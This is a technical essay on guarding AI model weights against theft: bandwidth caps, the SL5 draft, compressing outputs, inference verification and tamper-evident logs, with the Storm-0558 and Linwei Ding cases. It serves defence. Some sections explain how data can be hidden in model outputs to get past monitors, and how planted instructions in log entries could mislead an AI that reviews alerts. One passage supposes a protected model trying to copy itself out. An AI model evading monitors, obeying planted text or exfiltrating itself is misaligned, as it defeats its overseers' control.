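A cap is useless if data can leave the enclave by a route the cap doesn't cover. The most likely route is a cable that somebody installed for a good reason and forgot, such as a contractor's temporary connection from when the site was built, or a link that a storage system still uses to send nightly backups to another building. At 1 Gbit/s, an attacker could copy the example model out over such a link in 2.2 hours.

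Management networks are easy to overlook because they don't carry the laboratory's work. Most data-centre servers contain a second small computer with its own network port, which lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. This computer keeps running when the server is off and often has deep access to the server's hardware. Switches, power supplies and cooling equipment have similar connections, and the company that maintains them may expect to reach them over the internet. All these networks must end inside the enclave or pass through the same cap. Administrators who need to restart a server would then work from a terminal in the building.

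The site's construction can make stray links easier to find. Greenblatt suggests a data centre where people, power and data cables all come in through a single entrance, with thick concrete everywhere else and shielding against radio signals. Inspectors would then have one place to check. In an existing building, they would have to trace every cable by hand, compare the result with the network diagram, and repeat this after any construction work.

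Per-server limits can also fail because they add up. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time. If each server had its own 1 Mbit/s limit, together they could send 10 Gbit/s, enough to leak the 1 TB model in 13 minutes. The cap therefore belongs at the edge of the enclave, where it covers all the servers together. A backup link needs the same care, because two links active at the full rate would double the cap.

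Emergency exceptions are probably the greatest danger, because the people who grant them have the authority to do so and are under pressure. Raising a 1 Mbit/s cap to 100 Mbit/s for one day lets out 1.08 TB, more than the whole example model. A team might well ask for this if its training run is failing and an outside expert is waiting for the data. An intruder could also cause the failure to get the cap lifted. It is safer to bring the expert to the data, or to have two custodians approve the specific files and carry them out on an encrypted drive, although the cap cannot stop a custodian from putting the wrong files on the drive. The enclave's operators should practise these alternatives in advance, so that lifting the cap is never the fastest solution.

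### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 requirement

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer limiting outgoing bandwidth to protect model weights. In May 2025, it introduced more than 100 new security measures for Claude Opus 4, including bandwidth controls it called "preliminary." It considered most of the measures it highlighted established practice elsewhere, but described the bandwidth controls as more unusual and experimental. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks suspicious.

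The limits were not yet low enough to do what Greenblatt had in mind. Anthropic expected to reach rates "over time" at which a thief who had compromised much of its systems could hardly copy the weights before someone noticed. Such a cap depends on how quickly a theft is detected rather than on how soon the weights become obsolete. The company did not give the rate or say whether hardware or software enforced it. It also said it still needed to reduce the number of exceptions to its security controls in general. The controls show that a working laboratory can operate with some limit on its traffic, but not that the limit would stop a state, since the standard excluded states that target Anthropic specifically.

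The most immediate benefit was that Anthropic understood its own network better. To limit outgoing data, its engineers had to find out what was leaving and why, which also helped them detect and respond to intrusions. Any developer would gain the same benefits from the first software rule. The company also treated the controls as preparation for moving weights to air-gapped networks if that became necessary.

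Little has become public since then. In a summary of their work on hidden channels, Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that the company "has adopted upload limits". They add that the only channel a provider can't easily restrict is the text a model sends to its users. Rinberg's post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. A cap that allowed that much text would delay the theft of a 1 TB model by only about a day.

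The SL5 draft goes further than Anthropic did. Its version of NIST control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, requires hardware to limit the outbound flow from every weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want this cap to prevent the theft of weights "even if attempts go undetected", so a developer that follows the draft can't justify a high rate by citing good monitoring. The developer has to set the cap by obsolescence or by a total budget. The draft asks for monitoring and a count of the bandwidth used in addition to the hard limit.

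Like Greenblatt's argument, the control depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If it isn't, the draft says that the developer needs other controls, but doesn't specify them. To keep the outputs small, the draft suggests processing them inside the enclave first, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or combining many results into one summary.

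The draft sets no number for the cap and lists the specific thresholds among its open questions. It tells developers to base the limit on model size and the attackers they expect, so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". One figure would not suit every developer, because the right cap for a 10 TB model is ten times that for a 1 TB model. The task force could still fix the assumptions behind the figure, such as how many years theft should take and how many bits per weight remain after compression. Otherwise, one developer could assume no compression and a theft lasting 93 days, while another assumes sevenfold compression and a theft lasting five years. For the same 1 TB model, the first would set a cap of 1 Mbit/s and the second about 7 kbit/s, and both could claim to meet the requirement.

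## Working and serving users under the cap

A 7 kbit/s cap would protect the 1 TB example model for five years, even if thieves compressed the weights sevenfold. At that rate, a single 1,000-token answer takes almost five seconds to send. One researcher could work at that speed, but a whole laboratory has to share the link, and answers are only part of the traffic. Interpretability teams need measurements from inside the model, the security team needs logs, and engineers need copies of the weights for backups or for training at another site.

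### What competes for the link

The table gives rough sizes for a model with about a trillion weights behind a 1 Mbit/s cap.

| Data | Size | Time to send | Better arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 1,000-token answer | 4 kB | 0.03 seconds | Send it |
| Everything the model computes between its layers while writing that answer | 1 GB | 2.3 hours | Analyse it in the enclave and send the result |
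| A day of security logs from 1,000 servers, each writing one 500-byte entry a second | 43 GB | 4 days | Store it in the enclave and send alerts |
| A checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) | 1 TB or more | 93 days or more | Keep it in the enclave; carry backups on encrypted drives |
| One exchange of weight changes with another training site | 2 TB | 185 days | Encrypted drives, or train at one site |

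The second row uses MAI-Thinking-1's published dimensions. With 78 layers, 6,656 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, a record of the model's internal state takes up about 1 MB per token, roughly 260,000 times the size of the token itself. Interpretability researchers therefore have to run their analysis programs where the data is stored, because the records are too large to export under the cap.

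The security team has good reason to copy logs out of the enclave quickly, before an intruder can alter them. But an intruder could disguise weights as log entries, so the logs have to share the capped link.

### Internal research

Text takes little bandwidth to send. At about four bytes per token, a 1 Mbit/s link carries about 31,000 tokens a second, or 2.7 billion a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through five or six tokens a second, so the link could supply more than 5,000 people reading continuously.

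AI agents need much more. *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, an article by the hosting company Atlas Cloud, reproduces DeepSeek's statistics for 24 hours in February 2025, when DeepSeek's models generated text at an average of 20 to 22 tokens a second. The next table uses 21 tokens a second to estimate how many answers each cap can carry at once.

| Cap | Time to steal the 1 TB model with sevenfold compression | Tokens per day | Simultaneous answers |
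| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 2.7 billion | About 1,500 |
| 18 kbit/s | 2 years | 49 million | 27 |
| 7 kbit/s | 5 years | 19 million | 10 |

A 1 Mbit/s cap is comfortable for researchers querying the model, but caps low enough to make stealing the weights take longer than the model's useful life would support a few dozen agents at most. The 100 GB lifetime budget is about as tight. It allows 25 billion tokens in total, or 23 million a day over three years. A laboratory that wants to automate its research would probably need many times that, so it would have to reduce what each agent sends out.

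### A public service

A public service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 TB of text, an average of about 370 Mbit/s. That daily output is four times the size of the example model, so a thief who took over the whole link could copy the weights in six hours, or in 52 minutes with the sevenfold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model.

Real services operate on this scale. Atlas Cloud describes a 24-hour period in which DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. At four bytes each, the generated tokens come to 672 GB. Each model has 671 billion weights, or 671 GB at one byte per weight, so DeepSeek's service sent out about as much text in a day as one model's weights take up.

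Google handles far more tokens, over 3.2 quadrillion a month across all its products, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier, according to its *I/O 2026* (2026) and Fortune (2026). Its developer APIs process about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day. These totals include prompts, which never have to leave the enclave. If answers make up 22 per cent of the developer traffic, as they did at DeepSeek, that traffic alone sends out about 24 TB a day, though many different models produce it.

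Greenblatt expected a better ratio when he proposed upload limits. He reasoned that a developer's best model would generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, because a developer that expected heavier use would do better to spend more on training. Getting the most capability from a given amount of training computation uses only about 20 tokens per weight, so he thought lifetime output and model size might be roughly comparable.

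His example is a then-hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of compressed weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. The books total 800 trillion tokens, or 3,200 TB at four bytes per token, which is 32 times the size of the weights. The plan works only if the developer can compress each token to 0.1 bits, which would reduce the text to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

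DeepSeek's figures suggest that this was too optimistic for a popular service. Greenblatt's example has eight tokens of output for every byte of weights, a ratio that V3 and R1 together would have reached in 32 days. After a year at the same rate, their output would total about 770 GB even at 0.1 bits per token, more than either model's weights. A cap alone cannot protect a model that serves the public on this scale, though it might protect a very large model with few customers. Greenblatt named the ratio of output to weights as his main uncertainty.

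### Sending less

The most effective way to save bandwidth is to run programs that need a lot of data inside the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest in the SL5 draft. Suppose a researcher wants to grade a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Sending out those 4 GB would take nearly nine hours at 1 Mbit/s. If the grading program runs inside, only the scores have to leave. But the developer has to test and sign each program it moves in, and each one gives an intruder more code to attack.

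Removing the model's reasoning from the output, as the draft also suggests, cuts traffic by 90 per cent if a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer. Similarly, when a model writes several answers and picks the best one, Greenblatt would send out only the chosen answer. He would store the rest in the data centre for later inspection and have another AI monitor all of it. This storage matters because reasoning can show that a model is misbehaving, and researchers outside the enclave would no longer see it.

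For automated research, Thiergart and colleagues propose that the covered model send out only a high-level plan for each experiment. Less capable models on the surrounding SL5 network would turn the plan into code and run it. A 2,000-token plan takes up 8 kB, compared with 2 MB for a training pipeline of 50,000 lines. This saves bandwidth only if the weaker models can carry out the plan. They are most likely to fail on difficult experiments, where the developer most needs the covered model.

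Customers who process a model's answers further and need only the end result could rent machines in a neighbouring data centre. Greenblatt suggests subsidising this and putting a second upload limit around the neighbouring site, so that most of the text never leaves the two sites. This would not help with ordinary chatbot users, who read the answers themselves.

The developer can compress the text that still has to leave. Language models are good at this because they assign a probability to every possible next token, and likely tokens need fewer bits. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of one half and about 0.014 bits for a probability of 99 per cent. In Greenblatt's scheme, identical copies of a weaker model run on both sides of the cap. The inner copy uses its predictions to encode the protected model's answer, and the outer copy makes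 the same predictions to decode it. The developer must be able to tolerate the theft of the weaker model, which compresses best after training to imitate the protected model.

Fabien Roger tested this for Greenblatt's article on small open models and got below one bit per token. He used a favourable case, in which the larger model always chose its most likely token, and even then 0.1 bits per token seemed unachievable without further measures.

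Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) improved on the earlier methods in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They halved the compressed size by adapting the small model to the subject of the text, and reduced it further by having the strong model shorten its answer before compression. The table applies the main compression ratios to a service that produces a trillion tokens a day.

| Method | Size relative to plain text | Sent per day | Time to steal the 1 TB model with sevenfold compression |
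| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 1 | 4 TB | 52 minutes |
| Ordinary file compression | 0.33 | 1.3 TB | 2.6 hours |
| Compression with a language model | 0.1 | 400 GB | 9 hours |
| Shorter rewrite, then compression with a language model | 0.03 | 120 GB | 29 hours |
| Greenblatt's hoped-for 0.1 bits per token | 0.003 | 12.5 GB | 12 days |

None of these would delay a thief for long, although internal research would benefit a great deal. If answers were reduced to 3% of their original size, a 7 kbit/s link could carry more than 300 at once instead of ten.

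The most extreme method in the same paper sends ten bits out of the enclave instead of text. A small model outside drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a particular step is correct. An identical small model inside can reproduce the draft and the questions, so only the strong model's ten answers have to cross the boundary, at one bit each. The small model outside then uses them to revise its draft. With Anthropic's Haiku as the small model and Opus as the strong one, this closed 23 to 72 per cent of the capability gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

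This result is less impressive in light of a control experiment in which Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions without Opus. On school maths problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved, Haiku corrected 19 per cent alone and 23 per cent with Opus's answers. The largest gain from Opus was in geometry, from 28 to 37 per cent, while in algebra Haiku did slightly better alone. Much of the improvement therefore came from letting the small model reason for longer. Ten bits from a larger model cannot yet replace its full answer for people who use it because it is better than the small one.

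### Hidden channels

A patient thief who controlled the inference servers could hide pieces of the weights in real answers, since users would notice if the thief took over the whole link. A language model can usually continue a sentence in several reasonable ways, and the choice among them can carry information to someone who knows what to look for, while the answer still reads normally. The timing and length of messages can also carry hidden information, which the developer can limit by sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths.

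*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Adam Karvonen, 2024) proposes a cheap defence in which a small language model scores all outgoing data and flags or blocks anything to which it assigns low probability. This would catch weights written out directly, because they look nothing like language. The filter can tolerate many false alarms because even if 100 MB of flagged text got out every day, 2 TB of weights would take 20,000 days to leave.

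A commenter objected that an attacker can spread the weights through natural-looking text, which the filter would pass. If the text is predictable enough to pass, the developer can also compress it and set a lower cap, which is easier to enforce. Supporters of the filter answered that it still reduces how much data an attacker can hide in each message and that it works best against an intruder who controls only some of the machines. The objection is correct for an intruder who controls the inference servers, so the filter is mainly an inexpensive way to catch crude attempts.

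### Recomputing a sample of answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose a stronger check in their paper on verifying inference, published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. The check works because an honest server has very little freedom in what it writes. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. With the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should choose the same tokens again, except for a few that change because of small rounding differences in the arithmetic.

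The check works as follows:

1. A gateway between the inference servers and the users records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and its code.
2. A separate verification server draws a random sample of the records, which the intruder must not be able to predict.
3. The verification server runs each prompt and its finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. This yields the probabilities at every position at once and takes several times less computing than writing the answer again.
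4. Using the recorded seed, it works out which token an honest server would have chosen at each position, and estimates how likely it is that rounding explains the token in the record.
5. It rates a token safe if that likelihood is high enough. If the likelihood is too low, it rates the token suspicious if the model considered it among the likeliest few, and dangerous otherwise.
6. The security team combines the ratings by user, machine or period and investigates any pattern.

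The check also limits how much an undetected thief can hide. If k tokens would pass at a given position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits. For an answer of n tokens, the limit is

hidden data ≤ log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ

An intruder can't hide any data at a position where only one token would pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding allowed more than one token at about 2 per cent of positions. If two tokens would pass at each of these, a 1,000-token answer could hide 20 bits. Without the check, an intruder who could pick any token could hide about 16 bits at each position, or about 16,000 in the whole answer.

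The experiments covered four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. If a service sends out 1 TB of text a day, stealing a 1 TB model could take about one day without the check but would take at least 200 days with it.

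The slowdown is calculated from the upper limit on how much data a thief could hide, not measured in an actual theft, and a real thief would probably hide less. However, the 200-day figure is for uncompressed weights. With sevenfold compression, the theft would take about 29 days, or seven days if the service produced a trillion tokens a day. Compressing the answers would not slow the theft much further, because compression removes the predictable part of the text and leaves the choices in which the thief hides data.

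The paper gives two false-positive rates for the same result, below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. Both rates are per token. At 1 per cent, an honest 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average, so a developer could not block an answer over a single flagged token. At 0.01 per cent, about one such answer in 20 would contain a false alarm, and the developer could feasibly regenerate those answers.

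The verification server can leave most traffic unchecked. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The larger sample is more realistic for planning, because a single odd answer is weak evidence.

Internal research could benefit more than a public service. With a 1 Mbit/s cap, a 200-fold slowdown would increase the time needed to steal the example model from 13 days to about seven years, if only checked text can leave the enclave. The SL5 draft would still rule out the higher cap because it does not let developers rely on detection. In a less strict design, the check could make a practical bandwidth safe enough.

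All of this depends on a trustworthy verification server and a log that the intruder cannot alter or bypass. The server needs its own copy of the weights, which makes it a target, but it only needs to send out its verdicts, so its cap can be far lower than that of the inference servers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping it offline most of the time, or having separate teams run several such servers. The intruder must also have no control over the seeds, because someone who could try seeds until the model wrote the desired words would pass every check.

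Commercial services may also leave more room for hidden data than the test machines did. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5 per cent of positions, compared with 0.2 per cent for a Llama model on their own equipment. An intruder could search for prompts that make the model diverge more often. The check became slightly less effective with long prompts. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

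Verification does not prevent anyone from using the model's answers to imitate it, since those answers are genuine. It also works only if the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as a timing channel or a stolen drive.

### Training across several sites

In ordinary training, each group of machines works on different data, and the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per change, each site has to send 2 TB at every step, and a step may take only seconds. Developers that train this way across several data centres therefore need very fast links between them.

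The SL5 draft allows only encrypted drives for bulk transfers between enclaves, so Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may not be feasible. They mention a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange their changes by drive once a day.

Drives can carry enough data, since a courier who delivers 2 TB once a day achieves an average of 185 Mbit/s, but the wait between deliveries is a problem. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site completes 8,640 steps before it receives data from the other, and the two copies of the model diverge.

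Research on low-communication training suggests that sites can train separately between occasional exchanges. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of machines trains alone for about 500 steps before the groups average their changes. With eight groups, DiLoCo did as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data, but the models had at most 400 million weights. At ten seconds a step, 500 steps take 83 minutes. Couriers might be able to carry the changes that often between two buildings in the same city, but not across a continent. With a daily exchange, each site would train alone about 17 times longer than in those experiments, on a model thousands of times larger. The DiLoCo result makes daily exchange worth testing on a lower-risk model, but does not show that it would work.

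Reinforcement learning may be better suited to moving weights by courier. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Several enclaves can produce attempts independently and send them to the site that updates the weights. Because the attempts are text, a 1 Mbit/s link can carry 2.7 billion tokens a day. Couriers would still have to carry the new weights back on drives, so the other enclaves would always use a model about a day old. That delay does more harm when the model is changing quickly.

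Frequent deliveries also create a new opportunity for theft. A thief who already has an older copy of the model can sometimes reconstruct the current one from a drive of weight changes. A 100-day run with a daily exchange between two sites involves 200 journeys, and the bandwidth cap covers none of them. The decryption keys must never travel with the drives, and two custodians should accompany each drive and confirm its arrival.

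The task force has not settled whether long-distance network connections could be secure enough to replace the drives, even with several encryption devices in series, and it is asking for evidence. Until someone provides it, a developer should plan to train a covered model at a single site. The developer has to decide this early because that site must have all the chips and electricity for the run.

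## Keeping logs that an intruder cannot alter unnoticed

A bandwidth cap gives a security team more time to respond to a theft, but the team can use that time only if it notices the theft, and for that it mostly depends on logs. Microsoft doesn't define "enhanced logging", so a developer has to decide what to record, where to keep the logs, how long to keep them and who will read them.

### What enhanced logging adds

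Ordinary company logs cover logins, failed passwords, changes to accounts and software errors. They would show that an engineer logged in at nine and logged out at six, but not that the engineer read all of a model's weights in between. The table lists what a developer would need to add for a critical model, as inferred from the theft routes discussed so far.

| Event | What to record | What it could reveal |
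| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to weights | Person, program, file, amount read and the two approvals | A read that nobody approved, or one much larger than the job needs |
| Commands and program starts on a workstation | The full command, the program's hash and whatever launched it | An editor that suddenly starts an unknown script |
| Attestation results | Start-up values, time, and whether the server accepted them | A workstation whose firmware changed overnight |
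| Storage and port events | Drives, keyboards and cables connected or removed; cases opened | A malicious cable or a missing drive |
| Outgoing volume | Bytes per user, per machine and per day | Slow copying that never reaches the alarm rate |
| Physical entry | Badge, door, time of entry and exit, and escort | A technician at a rack with no work order |

These entries are most useful in combination. For example, a login from an engineer's terminal looks normal on its own but suspicious if the door record shows that the engineer has gone home. To compare entries, the developer needs accurate clocks on every machine and a way to trace every action to a named person. Shared administrator accounts hide who took an action. If AI agents do some of the work, each agent needs its own identity, linked to the person who started it.

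The log also has to cover every machine, because an intruder will prefer one that records nothing. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that over 99 per cent of its network devices sent their security logs to a central system, but it said only that "the majority" of other production equipment on its internal networks did so. It also said that monitoring requires an up-to-date inventory. This is easier to keep for an enclave, which is small enough for its machines to be counted by hand.

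### Moving the record out of reach

An intruder who takes control of a server can alter or delete any log entries stored only there. If the server forwards its entries once an hour, the intruder has up to an hour to delete the evidence of the break-in. Forwarding them within a second usually puts a record of the attack's first steps on another machine before the intruder has the power to delete anything.

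The other machine, the log store, should receive entries over a one-way link, so that nobody can log in to it from a captured server. A billion events a day at 500 bytes each come to 500 GB a day, or an average of 46 Mbit/s, far more than the capped link out of the enclave can carry. The log store should therefore be inside the enclave, in its own locked room, and only alerts should be sent outside.

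Because a one-way link returns no confirmations, each server should number its entries so that the log store can raise an alarm when a number is missing. Each server should also send a short entry every few seconds to show that its logging still works. If the entries stop, someone should go and inspect the server.

The administrators of the weight servers should have no accounts on the log store, and the log administrators should have no access to weights. Deleting entries or shortening the retention period should require one person from each group. Otherwise a single recruited administrator could copy the weights and then remove the evidence. Analysts need to search the log but not edit it, and the store should record their searches.

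### A chain of three entries

Someone who does gain control of the log store can still rewrite it. Chained hashes make the change detectable. The store computes each new hash from the entry and the previous hash, as a workstation's security chip does at start-up:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

In a toy example, each log entry is the number of megabytes that one user sent out. The hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry, divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 500 and the first entry is 12, so the first hash is the remainder of 31 × 500 + 12, which is 377. An intruder then changes the second entry from 400 to 4.

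| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 377 | 377 |
| 2 | 400 | 988 | 592 |
| 3 | 9 | 367 | 199 |

If the intruder changes only the entry, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets 592 but finds 988 in the log. If the intruder corrects that hash, the mismatch moves to the third entry. Recomputing every later hash makes the log consistent again, but it then ends in 199. The chain therefore protects the record only if someone else knows that the original final hash was 367.

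The log store should send its latest hash to a system that a different team controls. Sending a 32-byte hash every minute uses about 46 kB a day, a small share of even a very low bandwidth cap. An intruder can still rewrite entries that arrived after the last hash was sent, so the interval between hashes should be short.

The toy function is too weak for real use because the intruder could also change the third entry from 9 to 177, which would make the altered chain end in 367 again. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement entry when the chain uses a standard function such as SHA-256.

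Checking one entry in a long chain means recomputing every hash after it. Large logs often arrange the hashes in a tree instead, combining them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, up to a single value. With a tree, about 30 hashes, less than 1 kB of data, are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a billion entries. The public logs that record websites' security certificates use this method.

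A chain cannot restore deleted entries, so the developer also needs a second copy of the log. Nor can the chain show events that were never logged, either because an intruder switched off the recording or because the server wasn't configured to record them. It also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If a captured server logs that it sent out 4 MB when it sent 400 MB, the chain will still verify. To catch this, the developer needs to check the servers' figures against an independent measurement, such as the counter on the outgoing fibre.

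### The log that exposed Storm-0558

In 2023 one type of log entry exposed a state intrusion that Microsoft had missed. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. The key let the group forge tokens and read email in Microsoft's cloud, and it reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The official account is a 2024 review by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts.

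The US State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its security team had written for unusual entries in an audit log. The log recorded when a program opened messages, and only customers with a premium licence got it. A record of logins alone would have helped little, because Microsoft's systems accepted the forged tokens as genuine. Similarly, if someone uses a stolen credential to reach model weights, the login can look normal, but a record of what they then read may still look unusual.

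The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016, and by 2023 it no longer had logs that could show the theft. In September 2023 the company suggested that a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, had carried the key out of a protected system in April 2021. It later acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key. A company that doesn't know how a key was stolen can replace it, but can't be sure that it has fixed the weakness the intruder used.

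### What Google recorded about Linwei Ding

Google logged a theft of its AI secrets for almost a year before anyone there recognised it. Linwei Ding was a software engineer whose job gave him access to confidential material about the company's AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account.

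Google's monitoring was already more than ordinary. It recorded file transfers to outside storage services, the network addresses of logins, two-factor authentication and badge scans, and both software and analysts reviewed the data. One rule raised an alert if an employee's badge and account appeared in different places. The indictment gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Ding uploads the files |
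| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account while in China, and Google detects it |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he presented himself to investors in Beijing as head of a start-up, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |
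| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing |

According to The Wire China, the search on 29 December followed a tip to Google's security officials. The search came 587 days after the first upload. The logs were good enough to reconstruct the theft, but they had not triggered an effective alarm during it. Ding averaged about three files a day, too few for any reasonable volume limit to flag. A rule against uploads to personal accounts would have been more likely to catch the theft, and an air-gapped network would have cut off access to those accounts.

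Google could also have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. Once it had caught him sending files to a personal account, a search of his full history would have contradicted his statement, but Google apparently didn't run one until the tip arrived. Developers should run that search after every confirmed violation, which takes an analyst a few hours.

The badge records were misleading. Independent surveillance footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. The log correctly recorded the card but not who was holding it, and a hash chain would have preserved the misleading entries. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires multi-factor authentication at the entrances to protected rooms, which makes it harder to use someone else's badge.

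On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" at the time of the thefts that they would benefit the Chinese government, according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

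Ding's trade-secret convictions stand for now. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. The case is therefore good evidence about a trusted insider but does not establish a state operation. The secrets concerned chips and data-centre software, and the trial evidence ran to some 2,000 pages, which is far too little data for a bandwidth cap to matter.

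### How long to keep the record

When Google searched Ding's history, the newest of the 2022–2023 uploads was 241 days old. A 180-day log would have contained none of them, a one-year log would have missed the first seven months of uploads, and a two-year log was long enough to include them all.

In September 2024, Microsoft reported that it was introducing a two-year minimum retention period for security logs across its production infrastructure and services, and had already done so for its identity systems. Customers of Microsoft 365, its office and email service, get 180 days of retention by default, up from 90, and no longer need the top-tier licence to get the audit logs in the standard package. Microsoft listed its work on the review board's logging recommendations as still in progress.

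Keeping logs for the life of the secret they help protect is a better rule than keeping them for any fixed number of years. Two years of logs might not have solved the Storm-0558 case. Microsoft once thought the key had leaked in April 2021, 26 months before the intrusion was discovered. Microsoft says the logs for its identity systems cover the whole life of the signing keys now in use.

A developer should keep logs for longer than the bandwidth cap would force a theft of the weights to take, and longer still for a model that could help someone build a weapon. If the cap forces a theft to take five years and the developer deletes logs after two, the record of how the thief got in will be gone long before the copy is complete. At 500 GB a day, five years of uncompressed logs would take up about 910 TB, or 38 hard drives of 24 TB each. The drives would cost little compared with the servers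 in the enclave.

### A thousand alerts a day

Someone still has to investigate the alerts. Suppose the protected network produces a billion events a day and the detection software raises a false alarm for one event in a million. Even this excellent error rate yields 1,000 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, they take 167 hours to investigate, which is a day's work for about 21 full-time analysts. Covering weekends takes 29 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Nearly all the alerts will be harmless, and analysts who have closed thousands of false alarms tend to close new alerts quickly.

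An enclave's logs are easier to check because little should happen there. Only signed programs run, and only a few people can approve access to weights. Monitoring software can therefore match each event to a permission instead of guessing what looks unusual. If ten uses of a decryption key were approved in a day and the log shows eleven, one use needs an explanation. Microsoft has moved in this direction, and any interaction with the systems that hold its signing keys now pages someone.

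AI can take over some of the remaining work. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested 148 analysts on prepared investigations, with some using an AI agent from the security company Dropzone AI. Those with the agent finished 45 to 61 per cent faster and were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate. If that speed carried over, 8 to 12 analysts could do the work of the 21. The result is encouraging but limited, because Dropzone AI took part in the study and the analysts were not facing a state trying to stay hidden.

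The savings are larger if the AI closes alerts by itself. Suppose it dismisses 900 of the 1,000 and passes on the rest. People need about 17 hours to check the remaining 100 and another 7.5 hours to recheck a random 5 per cent of the dismissed ones, so three analysts a day would be enough. But the AI might dismiss an alert caused by a real theft. A 5 per cent recheck has only a 5 per cent chance of catching a single wrongly dismissed alert, though a theft that goes on for months would probably cause many.

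An intruder can also attack the AI that reviews alerts by planting instructions in log entries, which contain text that outsiders may control, such as file names. These instructions could persuade the AI to treat an alert as harmless. The AI should therefore be unable to delete entries or change the rules, and some alerts should always go to a person, including every unmatched access to weights. The developer should also avoid using the protected model to review its own activity, in case the model is trying to copy itself out.

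### What a log gives away

A detailed log is itself worth stealing because it shows which machines hold the weights, who can approve access, when those people work and which events raise an alarm. A state could use it to choose whom to recruit and how to avoid detection. The log store therefore needs protection comparable to that of the weight servers. The bandwidth cap won't stop the theft of something as small as a list of approvers.

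Logs may also contain secrets recorded by accident. Engineers sometimes type passwords or keys as part of a command, and a log of full commands will keep them for years. The collection software should remove anything that looks like a key before storing an entry, and programs should fetch keys from protected hardware so that nobody has to type them. It is usually enough to log a file's name and hash without its contents.

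Crash dumps need particular care because they copy whatever was in memory. Microsoft has restricted access to dumps from its production systems to keep secrets from crossing security boundaries. On a server running a protected model, the memory may include the weights. Engineers should analyse such dumps inside the enclave and delete them afterwards.

### Legal limits on monitoring employees

Thiergart and colleagues want employees with more access to be monitored more strictly. Monitoring would range from periodic checks of accounts and criminal records to intensive monitoring of what the custodians of the weights do on protected systems. They also want employees to be screened again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. One of their open questions is whether monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois.

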